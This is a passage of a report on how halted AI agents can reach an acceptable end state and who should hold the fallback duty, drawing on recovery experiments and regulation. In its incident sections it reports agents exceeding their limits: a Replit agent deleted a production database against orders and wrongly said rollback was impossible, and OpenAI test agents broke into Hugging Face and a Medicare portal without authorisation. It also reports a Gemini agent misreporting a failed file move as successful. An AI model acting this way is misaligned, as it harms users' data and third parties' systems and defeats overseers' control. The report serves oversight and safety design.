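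This ordering works only if someone has classified the steps correctly. *POLAR* (2026) derives a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so that a person can inspect it before approving the action. *DART* (2026) also addresses whether a rollback would still make sense. For example, if the airline has since dropped the original flight, a booking system might still accept the reinstated ticket, but the traveller could not use it.

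### A proposed definition

This reference proposes the following definition, which is its own and does not come from any standard. An AI agent is in a minimal risk condition when:

1. Neither the agent nor any sub-agent it started is running.
2. No pending action can take effect without a new decision.
3. Every action the agent started is finished, compensated, or on a list that names the person responsible for it.
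4. The agent's credentials do not work until someone restores them.

Ending the agent's main program only partly meets the first condition, because its sub-agents may still be running on other machines. The rule on pending actions covers emails scheduled for the next morning, queued payments and the ticket request that may still be on its way. If nobody can withdraw such a request, the agent has not yet reached its minimal risk condition and must wait until the outcome is known.

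The list makes the definition achievable, since there will always be some actions that the agent can't finish or compensate for. Each entry should record what the agent did, what remains open and when the options for undoing it expire. The person responsible also has to see the entry in time to act on it. Otherwise the list will be as little use as the promise of help was to robotaxi passengers stranded in Wuhan.

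Suspending the credentials (passwords, access keys and payment authorisations) prevents a restarted or hijacked agent from carrying on. It also prevents the agent from compensating for its earlier actions, so suspension normally has to come last. If someone may have taken control of the agent, the operator should suspend the credentials first and leave compensation to a separate system with its own credentials. Designers will probably need a hierarchy of end states, as they do for cars.

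As with cars, a minimal risk condition need not be a safe state. An agent that has published confidential patient records can meet all four conditions while the records spread.

Some existing work defines something close to a minimal risk condition for agents. Perera and colleagues cite a 2005 paper in which Unruh and others argued that agent systems often cannot restore full consistency and should aim for an acceptable state.

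*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact criterion. It describes a system of agents that repair failing cloud services. The system scores how badly a service is failing with a weighted sum of its alerts, breaches of service agreements and lost capacity. Each attempted repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands. If the score is higher afterwards than before, the system undoes the whole attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a repair with a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

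So an attempt should never leave the service in a worse state than it was in before. This is stricter than the definition above, because listing an item as open would not be enough. But the guarantee depends on the undo restoring the earlier state exactly and on only one agent making changes at a time. The rebooking agent could not restore the earlier state exactly, because the airline charges a fee.

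Pandya and colleagues borrow from control theory the idea of a safe set, which contains every state from which at least one course of action avoids failure indefinitely. A car in a bend can be in the safe set even though someone must keep steering it. This is too broad for a halted agent, because there may be nobody to take the next action, so the definition above requires that nothing is left running or pending.

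### A ticket cancelled and not replaced

When a task is interrupted, the system can freeze it and put it on a person's list, let the agent finish, or compensate for what the agent has already done. These three obvious responses can all end in the proposed minimal risk condition, and which is best depends on the expected loss.

Suppose an agent stops just after cancelling a traveller's ticket, and a person can deal with the case in eight hours. All figures are illustrative:

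- **Freeze.** The replacement fare rises by €30 an hour, so waiting costs 8 × €30 = €240.
- **Finish.** The agent buys the new ticket. There is a 5% chance that it makes a serious mistake, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date, which would cost €2,000. The expected loss is 5% × €2,000 = €100.
- **Compensate.** The airline reinstates the old ticket for €150. This is a simpler step, with a 1% chance of the same €2,000 loss, so the expected loss is €150 + 1% × €2,000 = €170.

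If the agent itself is faulty, the chance of a mistake is higher, say 20% for finishing and 4% for compensating.

| | Sound agent, person in 8 hours | Faulty agent, person in 8 hours | Sound agent, person in 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | €240 | €240 | €30 |
| Finish | €100 | €400 | €100 |
| Compensate | €170 | €230 | €170 |

Freezing is the best choice for a sound agent if help arrives within 3 hours and 20 minutes, and for a faulty one within 7 hours and 40 minutes. If help takes longer, a sound agent should finish and a faulty one should compensate. An operator can therefore make freezing, the simplest fallback, acceptable by having someone on call.

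Often nobody can tell at first whether the agent is faulty. If the chance of a fault is *q*, finishing costs an average of €100 + €300*q* and compensating costs an average of €170 + €60*q*, so finishing is cheaper when *q* is below about 29%. The reason for the halt helps in estimating *q*. If a power cut stopped the agent, a fault is unlikely and finishing makes sense. If a supervisor stopped it because it was behaving strangely, *q* is probably well above 29%.

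The calculation leaves out a lot. Fares may not rise steadily, and the last seat may sell at any moment. Somebody else may buy the seat the traveller gave up, which would rule out compensation. A traveller on the way to a funeral would care about more than the average loss. But even this rough comparison gives a different answer from the rule "when in doubt, stop", which would cost €240 in the first two cases.

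### What experiments on recovery have found

Evidence is still limited. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back an agent's actions. The experiments below also used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have surpassed.

The clearest result on the value of undoing comes from STRATUS. Chen and colleagues gave it 13 simulated cloud failures to repair, using the model GPT-4o, and compared three versions:

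| Version | Failures repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 s |
| Retry from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 s |
| Undo the last attempt, then retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 s |

Retrying without first undoing the failed attempt repaired only one more failure than not retrying, presumably because each failed attempt left the system more damaged for the next. In an example from Badrinarayan, a script creates an archive folder and then crashes because of a typo. The agent corrects the typo and runs the script again, but it now fails because the folder already exists, and the agent starts working on the wrong problem.

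With only 13 problems, one more success would change a rate by almost eight percentage points, but the gap of six problems is still hard to dismiss. The results on a second set of 18 failures are less convincing. STRATUS repaired half of them, but in eight cases it was helped by the fact that restarting a component removed the simulated fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix lasting faults such as a wrong configuration.

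SagaLLM tests whether an agent keeps track of what has already happened. In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four planning problems to four language models and to their own system, also called SagaLLM. In one problem, friends have to reach a wedding, and at 1 pm an accident triples the travel time to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan in which the driver, Pat, sets off for the airport shortly after 1 pm, although in the original plan he had been there since 12:40. An agent that made this kind of mistake with real bookings would compensate for actions it had not taken, or repeat ones it had. SagaLLM guards against this by keeping a permanent record of completed actions outside the model.

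The study reports examples but no success rates. It claims that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but describes the plan from OpenAI's o1 model as feasible, though not very precise. The problems were timetabling exercises, so the experiment did not test whether the system could cancel a real hotel booking.

Perera and colleagues criticise SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the compensating action and the details it needs, such as the booking number. Their own system first looks for pairs defined by the tool's developers, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", and uses a model only if there are none. They report that on complex problems it was at least 1.5 to 8 times as good as recovery by language models, measured by time and the amount of text the models had to process. These measures don't show whether the recovery undid everything it needed to.

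SABER, the study of airline and shop tasks, proposes a safeguard to prevent bad actions. The study compared each run with a correct solution. In every model tested, one extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by more than half, while an extra or missing search mattered far less. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the effect. Before each state-changing action, the safeguard reminds the agent of the rules and asks the user to confirm the action. On a corrected set of airline tasks, this raised the success rate of the model Qwen3 from 58.5% to 78.2%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4 by 8.2 percentage points. A language model played the user, but real users may confirm requests without reading them.

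The timing of confirmation requests also matters. If the rebooking agent asks once before cancelling and again before buying, a user who approves the cancellation and then goes to lunch is left without a ticket while the agent waits. Asking about both actions in a single question would avoid this. *SABER* (2026), an unrelated benchmark of the same name for coding agents, concluded that agents must preserve the state of the project they are working on as well as refuse unsafe requests.

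Pandya and colleagues trained a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one instead of blocking it. A monitor predicts whether the agent's next action will make a later failure unavoidable, and if so, a fallback policy chooses the replacement. In a driving simulation where agents steered by text commands, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs with this guardrail, 85.2% with a version that had perfect information about the car's position, and 39.5% with GPT-5, using minimal reasoning, in the same role.

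They also tested a guardrail that simply stopped when it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended then, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Adding a fallback policy to this guardrail barely helped, because its monitor looked only one step ahead and often detected the danger too late to recover. Like a driver taking over, a guardrail needs at least as much time before the danger as the recovery takes.

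Their shopping test is closer to the work of most agents. The agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with five for the small model it was based on. But GPT-4o also managed seven without special training, and a difference of two carts proves little. More worryingly, the driving guardrail's monitor recognised as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which the guardrail's own fallback policy failed to recover. Training such a guardrail also requires a realistic simulator, which may not exist for an agent that handles travel or payroll.

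### When the agent is what failed

In July 2025, two agents destroyed data and then gave their users no useful help in recovering it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells both cases from the users' posts, and one user has since deleted theirs.

In the first case, a user trying out Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, asked it to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. It then moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. The old folder was now empty, and the agent treated this as confirmation that the move had worked. When the user asked it to undo the move, it searched for the files in a place that had never existed.

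Stopping after the first command failed would have done no harm. By the time the user intervened, the loss could not be reversed because nobody had made a copy. Checking that the new folder existed would have prevented the loss.

In the other case, an agent from Replit, which makes programming software, deleted the production database of an entrepreneur, Jason Lemkin, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data.

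Vanlightly doubts that he would want an agent in the same state as the Gemini agent to attempt any repair, because it might do more damage. This is a serious objection to making compensation part of a minimal risk condition. Whatever caused the original error may also affect the repair, and each further action is another chance to do harm. On this view, the system should freeze the agent and call a person, even if that means a delay of some hours.

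The objection is right about the agent, but the agent does not have to carry out the compensation. In STRATUS, the part that undoes a failed repair works mechanically through a list of recorded changes, starting with the latest. Chen and colleagues describe it as "arguably not intelligent", which is an advantage here because it follows the record instead of relying on a model to recall what happened. STRATUS also rejects any action it could not undo, or replaces it with one it can. When an agent tries to delete a file, for example, the system moves the file to a backup instead. That rule would probably have saved the Gemini user's files.

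Separating the two also lowers the cost of compensating for a faulty agent in the rebooking example from €230 to €170, if a mechanical system reinstates the ticket and its error rate stays at 1% whatever is wrong with the agent. Freezing would then be better only if a person could arrive within 5 hours and 40 minutes.

The recovery system must also get its information separately from the agent. The Yokohama train's protection system failed because it relied on the same source as the motors, and a recovery system that relied on the Gemini agent's account would likewise have looked for the files in the missing folder. A recovery system should instead use the log and check the state of the files, bookings or accounts directly.

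Even then, a mechanical undo may, by following its instructions, reinstate a ticket for a flight that no longer runs or erase a colleague's later work. Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo is not yet practical where an action affects outside services or an application's internal state. A reasonable limit is to let the system compensate automatically only where someone defined the compensating action before the task began and a check confirms that nothing relevant has changed since. Everything else goes on the list for a person, with the deadline for acting.

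## Who would hold the fallback duty for an AI agent

A list of unfinished actions helps only if somebody is required to work through it, and somebody must first notice that the agent has failed and halt it. The candidates for these duties are the user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the developer of the AI model, the companies whose tools the agent uses, a separate supervising program and the agent itself. They have different information and powers, and some are much too slow.

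### Twenty refunds a minute

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers and issues refunds. Someone introduces an error while updating the shop's refund policy, and the agent starts refunding customers who only asked where their parcel was. It issues 20 wrong refunds a minute, averaging €50 each, or €1,000 a minute in total. The payment company waits 30 minutes before sending each refund, and the shop can cancel it until then. The figures are illustrative.

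The time condition from the start of this report therefore sets a 30-minute deadline. To avoid any loss, someone must notice the error, stop the agent and cancel the refunds before the first payment goes out.

| Who responds | Notice | Stop the agent | Cancel refunds | Total | Wrong refunds issued | Too late to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who reads an hourly report | 60 min | 5 min | 5 min | 70 min | 1,300 | 800 (€40,000) |
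| Employee on call, awake | 5 min | 10 min | 5 min | 20 min | 300 | None |
| Employee on call, asleep | 5 min | 40 min | 5 min | 50 min | 900 | 400 (€20,000) |
| Supervising program | 1 min | Under 1 s | 1 min | 2 min | 20 | None |

The first row is the worst case, in which the error begins just after a report. The second and third rows could describe the same employee responding to the same alert, meeting the deadline in the afternoon but missing it at night.

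Slowing the agent to two refunds a minute would cut every loss in the table by 90%, but the deadline would stay at 30 minutes. Holding refunds for two hours would extend the deadline, so there would be no loss even with the employee who gets the hourly report. Customers would hardly notice the wait, since refunds often take days to arrive. Few of an agent's actions are this easy to delay, though. A deleted file is gone at once, and a customer waiting for a reply will not wait two hours.

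Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, by researchers from companies, universities and civil society groups, lists financial transactions as irreversible. That is the prudent assumption when planning a fallback, although some customers would presumably return the money if the shop asked.

### Who can see the error, and who can undo it

| | Information available | Can stop | Can undo | Within 30 minutes? |
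|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Their own refund | Their own conversation | Their own refund, by returning it | No |
| Shop | Orders, refunds and the refund policy | The agent and its credentials | Refunds still on hold | If an alert reaches someone on call |
| Model developer | The model's inputs and outputs, if contracts and privacy rules allow | The model, possibly for every shop that uses it | Nothing at the shop | Unlikely |
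| Payment company | Amounts and frequency, without the reasons | Refunds through its own system | Refunds still on hold | Yes, with an automatic limit |
| Supervising program | The logs and records that the shop connects to it | The agent and its credentials | Actions with a compensation defined in advance | Yes, if its rules cover the error |
| Agent | Its own context and the replies from its tools | Itself | Whatever its tools allow | Only if it recognises the error |

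The agent's users here are the customers, who are the least likely to help because few people complain about an unexpected €50. The traveller in the previous section's rebooking example is better placed to help, because they know whether they still want the trip and will eventually notice that they have no ticket. A user can reasonably hold the fallback duty for a personal agent if its tasks can wait until the user is awake and has read the message.

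The model developer may have the broadest view. If a new version of the model made the same mistake at a hundred shops, the developer could spot a pattern that each shop would mistake for bad luck. But the developer does not know any shop's refund policy. Switching off the model to end one failure would also halt agents that were working properly, some of them between two linked actions, and could cause hundreds of fallbacks.

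The payment company can act without understanding the error. If it caps the shop's refunds at €10,000 an hour, the agent can issue 200 wrong refunds before the cap stops it after ten minutes. The shop then has 20 minutes to cancel them. The cap would also block legitimate refunds if the shop recalled a faulty product, so the two companies would need a quick way to raise it.

A supervising program is the fastest of the independent candidates. Partnership on AI describes automated monitoring that either halts an agent or refers the problem to a person. It warns that monitoring may cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor can overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Suppose the shop issues 2,000 refunds a day and the program wrongly flags 5% of them. If each of the 100 false alarms takes three minutes to check, the employee will spend five hours a day on them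 and probably start dismissing alarms unread.

An agent should not be solely responsible for stopping itself, because whatever caused its failure may also impair its decision to stop. OpenAI concluded from its July 2026 security incident that nobody should assume that any single control is fully robust.

The shop is the strongest candidate for the duty. It wrote the policy, chose the agent and can cancel the refunds, and it is the only party with both the information to recognise the error and the authority to correct it. It will often need a program to carry out the fallback before the deadline, but nobody can fine or sue a program, so the shop would still be responsible for testing it and for keeping someone on call for its alarms. The payment company and the model developer could have narrower duties, such as enforcing a limit or warning shops about a faulty version.

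### A failure that nobody notices

None of these arrangements works until somebody detects the failure. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took days to detect one failure and weeks to detect the other. OpenAI had built the models, deployed them and set their tasks, so the duty could not have passed to another company.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
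| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI discovers its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Time from first access to discovery | 9 days | 55 days |
| How the affected organisation found out | Detected the intrusion itself | Email from OpenAI, sent 10 September |

In the first incident, agents in an internal security test broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report describes earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected software offline. It resumed the security tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in began, when the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with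 one another.

Part of the problem was that OpenAI restarted the tests after repairing what it had found, but before it knew the full extent of the failure. Eurotunnel made a similar mistake in 2015, when a shuttle set off again without an inspection while a fire was starting in one of its lorries. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Halting the agents also took time. OpenAI stopped the active tests on 20 July and removed accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported they had shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had since found. Even the company running the agents can therefore find it hard to confirm the first condition in the proposed definition, that neither the agent nor any sub-agent is running.

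In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that Hugging Face's security team and agents had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems before the two companies' teams made contact. The platform performed part of the fallback without having agreed to. This supports giving platforms a duty to protect their own systems, but it would be unwise to rely on every platform being as capable.

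The Medicare case shows the risk of such reliance. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation in June. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), documents released by the Australian government put the access to the Medicare portal at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June local time (18 June UTC). The government's systems did not detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an investigation would examine why, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

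OpenAI found the access when the Hugging Face incident led it to review older runs, according to the company's explanation in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Its security team had documented the access by 12 August but took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness in its system on 15 September. OpenAI has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed, and it has apologised for its response.

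Whether the person on call takes ten minutes or ten hours to respond makes no difference when the delay is 55 days. The 29 days matter too, because only Services Australia could repair its portal. A fallback duty for agents should therefore include telling anyone whose systems the agent has affected, through a channel that somebody monitors.

These delays may not be typical of commercial agents, because the models ran in tests without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The company later applied its automatic review system to records from the Hugging Face incident and reports that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The test was OpenAI's own and done with hindsight, but it is some evidence that a supervising program could have shortened the delay. OpenAI already had such a program but was not using it on those runs.

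### What laws and frameworks assign

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that organisations deploying agents could be required to let users shut them down gracefully at any time. In its example, someone turns off an agent that has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting. The paper proposes a script, prepared in advance, to tell the two invitees that the meeting is off. The user would trigger the fallback, but most of the work would be done beforehand.

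The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission's *Article 14*). They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The provider must build in or specify these functions, and the deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system.

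The Act does not define a safe state. If the term means what it does in vehicle engineering, reducing risk to the lowest level available may not be enough. A button that only ended the rebooking agent's program after the agent had cancelled a ticket would probably not meet the requirement. The power to reverse an output is also of little use if the action cannot be undone.

Providers have some time to work this out. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

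Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI also covers ordinary business agents. The government launched it in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four areas: assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and the responsibility of end users. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even if another company supplied the agents (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

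This fits the conclusion that the shop should hold the duty. But accountability only determines who answers for the wrong refunds afterwards, so the shop still has to decide who is on call at night to cancel them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three areas of work as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. The research on identity could help with work left unfinished after a halt, though none of the three areas is specifically about that problem. If a payment company could tell which agent had sent a request, and on whose behalf, it could suspend that agent alone and would know whom to call. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), NIST was taking comments on the security of agents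 until 9 March and on a concept paper about identity until 2 April.

### Autonomy levels without a fallback holder

SAE's levels for cars specify who performs the fallback. Scales for AI agents mostly describe something else. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role while the agent is working:

| Level | User's role | What the user can do if something goes wrong |
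|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Carry on without the agent, which acts only on request or with approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Pause the agent and ask for changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Respond when the agent reports a problem that it cannot solve |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

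The right-hand column describes what users can do, but the scale doesn't give anyone a duty at any level to bring the agent's work to an acceptable end state. At Level 1 it is fairly obvious that the user would hold this duty, because the user is doing most of the work. It is no longer obvious by Level 4, where the agent contacts the user when a failure keeps it from continuing. That covers a missing password but not an error the agent hasn't noticed, as in the Gemini case.

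SAE's Level 5 driving system performs the fallback itself, but the only safeguard on a Level 5 agent is an off switch held by the person least involved in the task. That person has to recognise the failure from a log, and the switch stops all of the agent's activity, including any repair it has begun. Feng and colleagues leave open how the switch should be designed. They also doubt that the benefits of Level 5 agents outweigh the risks in most cases, and suggest that such agents may be justifiable in closed environments that prevent effects on the outside world. The Hugging Face incident began in an environment that OpenAI had meant to be closed.

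Autonomy scales can also use the same word differently. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 define a "consultant" as an AI that plays a substantive role when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human user. A contract that required "consultant-level autonomy" could therefore mean either arrangement, and neither would settle who is responsible for cleaning up after the agent halts.

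*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the Feng levels, calls for stricter controls at higher ones and cites SAE's scale as proof that such levels can serve as a basis for regulation. But SAE's scale is useful to regulators largely because it assigns the driving and the fallback to someone, and a scale for agents would need to assign the equivalent roles.

The "autonomy certificates" proposed by Feng and colleagues could also name an agent's fallback holder and the acceptable end states. Under the proposal, an independent body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. If the developer added a tool that could change a database, the certificate would need renewing. The proposed tests measure how much help an agent needs from a standby user to complete its tasks.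 An examiner could also test what the agent does when that user doesn't respond, much as approval under Regulation 157 depends on what a car does when its driver fails to take over.

### Borrowing from cars, trains and drones

A Level 3 car relies on a person who is ready to take over. This arrangement suits some AI agents better than it suits cars, because an agent that needs permission for a large refund can often wait an hour at no risk, while a car has to keep moving. The person may also know things that no log contains, such as a promise the shop made to a customer by phone.

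However, the person has to stay attentive. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve requests without reading them, and an employee who has approved 200 correct refunds is unlikely to examine the next one closely. Someone who supervises several agents may also get several requests at once. The arrangement fails completely if the agent does not detect that it should ask.

A system that stops itself, like a Level 4 car, can do so at any hour without waiting for a person. Software can halt easily, but reaching a good end state is harder, and a faulty agent would need the separate recovery system described in the previous section. Walker Smith's distinction between attainable and expected conditions would be useful here too. If a developer leaves out the log, freezing the agent may be the best attainable response, but it would still count as a failure because a properly designed agent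 could have done better.

Railways combine an automatic stop with a controller who recovers the train. The automatic stop is simple because it only has to enforce a limit, and an agent could have a limit similar to a train's movement authority. Suppose the shop's agent has permission to issue up to €5,000 in refunds, and a separate program renews the permission only after comparing recent refunds with the record of returned parcels. On an ordinary day, with 2,000 refunds of €50, each permission lasts about 72 minutes. During the error it runs out within five minutes, while every wrong refund is still on hold. If the checking program itself fails, the permission lapses and the agent stops.

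This comparison is imperfect because an agent has no protected track. Customers and colleagues keep changing the records a halted agent was using, so recovery gets harder every hour. Controllers can also be overloaded. If a faulty model update stops 300 agents, and five people each spend four minutes per agent, the last agent waits four hours. The five people could deal with only 35 agents in the 30 minutes for which the payment company holds a refund.

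A drone's programmed response needs no human at the moment of failure, and engineers can test it beforehand. The shop could program a similar response for its agent. If the supervising program received no log entries from the agent for a minute, the response would suspend the agent's credentials, cancel the refunds on hold and alert the employee on call. A false alarm on an ordinary day would cancel about 42 legitimate refunds, which the shop could reissue with an apology. During the error, up to 600 wrong refunds, worth €30,000, could be on hold, so the response is worth having even if most of its alarms are false.

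But a programmed response can fail in situations its author did not foresee. When the drone at Goodwood lost its link, its program held the throttle at its last setting, and the drone climbed into controlled airspace. Foresight is even harder for an agent that chooses its own steps, because the programmer cannot list in advance every task it might leave half-finished. The shop's response works because refunds are uniform and the payment company allows cancellation. If the agent also negotiated with suppliers, the program could suspend its credentials and call a person, but it would have to leave the negotiations as they stood.

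Ship designers prepare several end states and the order in which to try them. The shop could take a similar middle course and have the payment company first extend the hold on all refunds, then cancel them only if nobody responded within two hours. A false alarm would then only delay 42 customers' money. The payment company would have to offer such an extension, and the shop would have to arrange it in advance.
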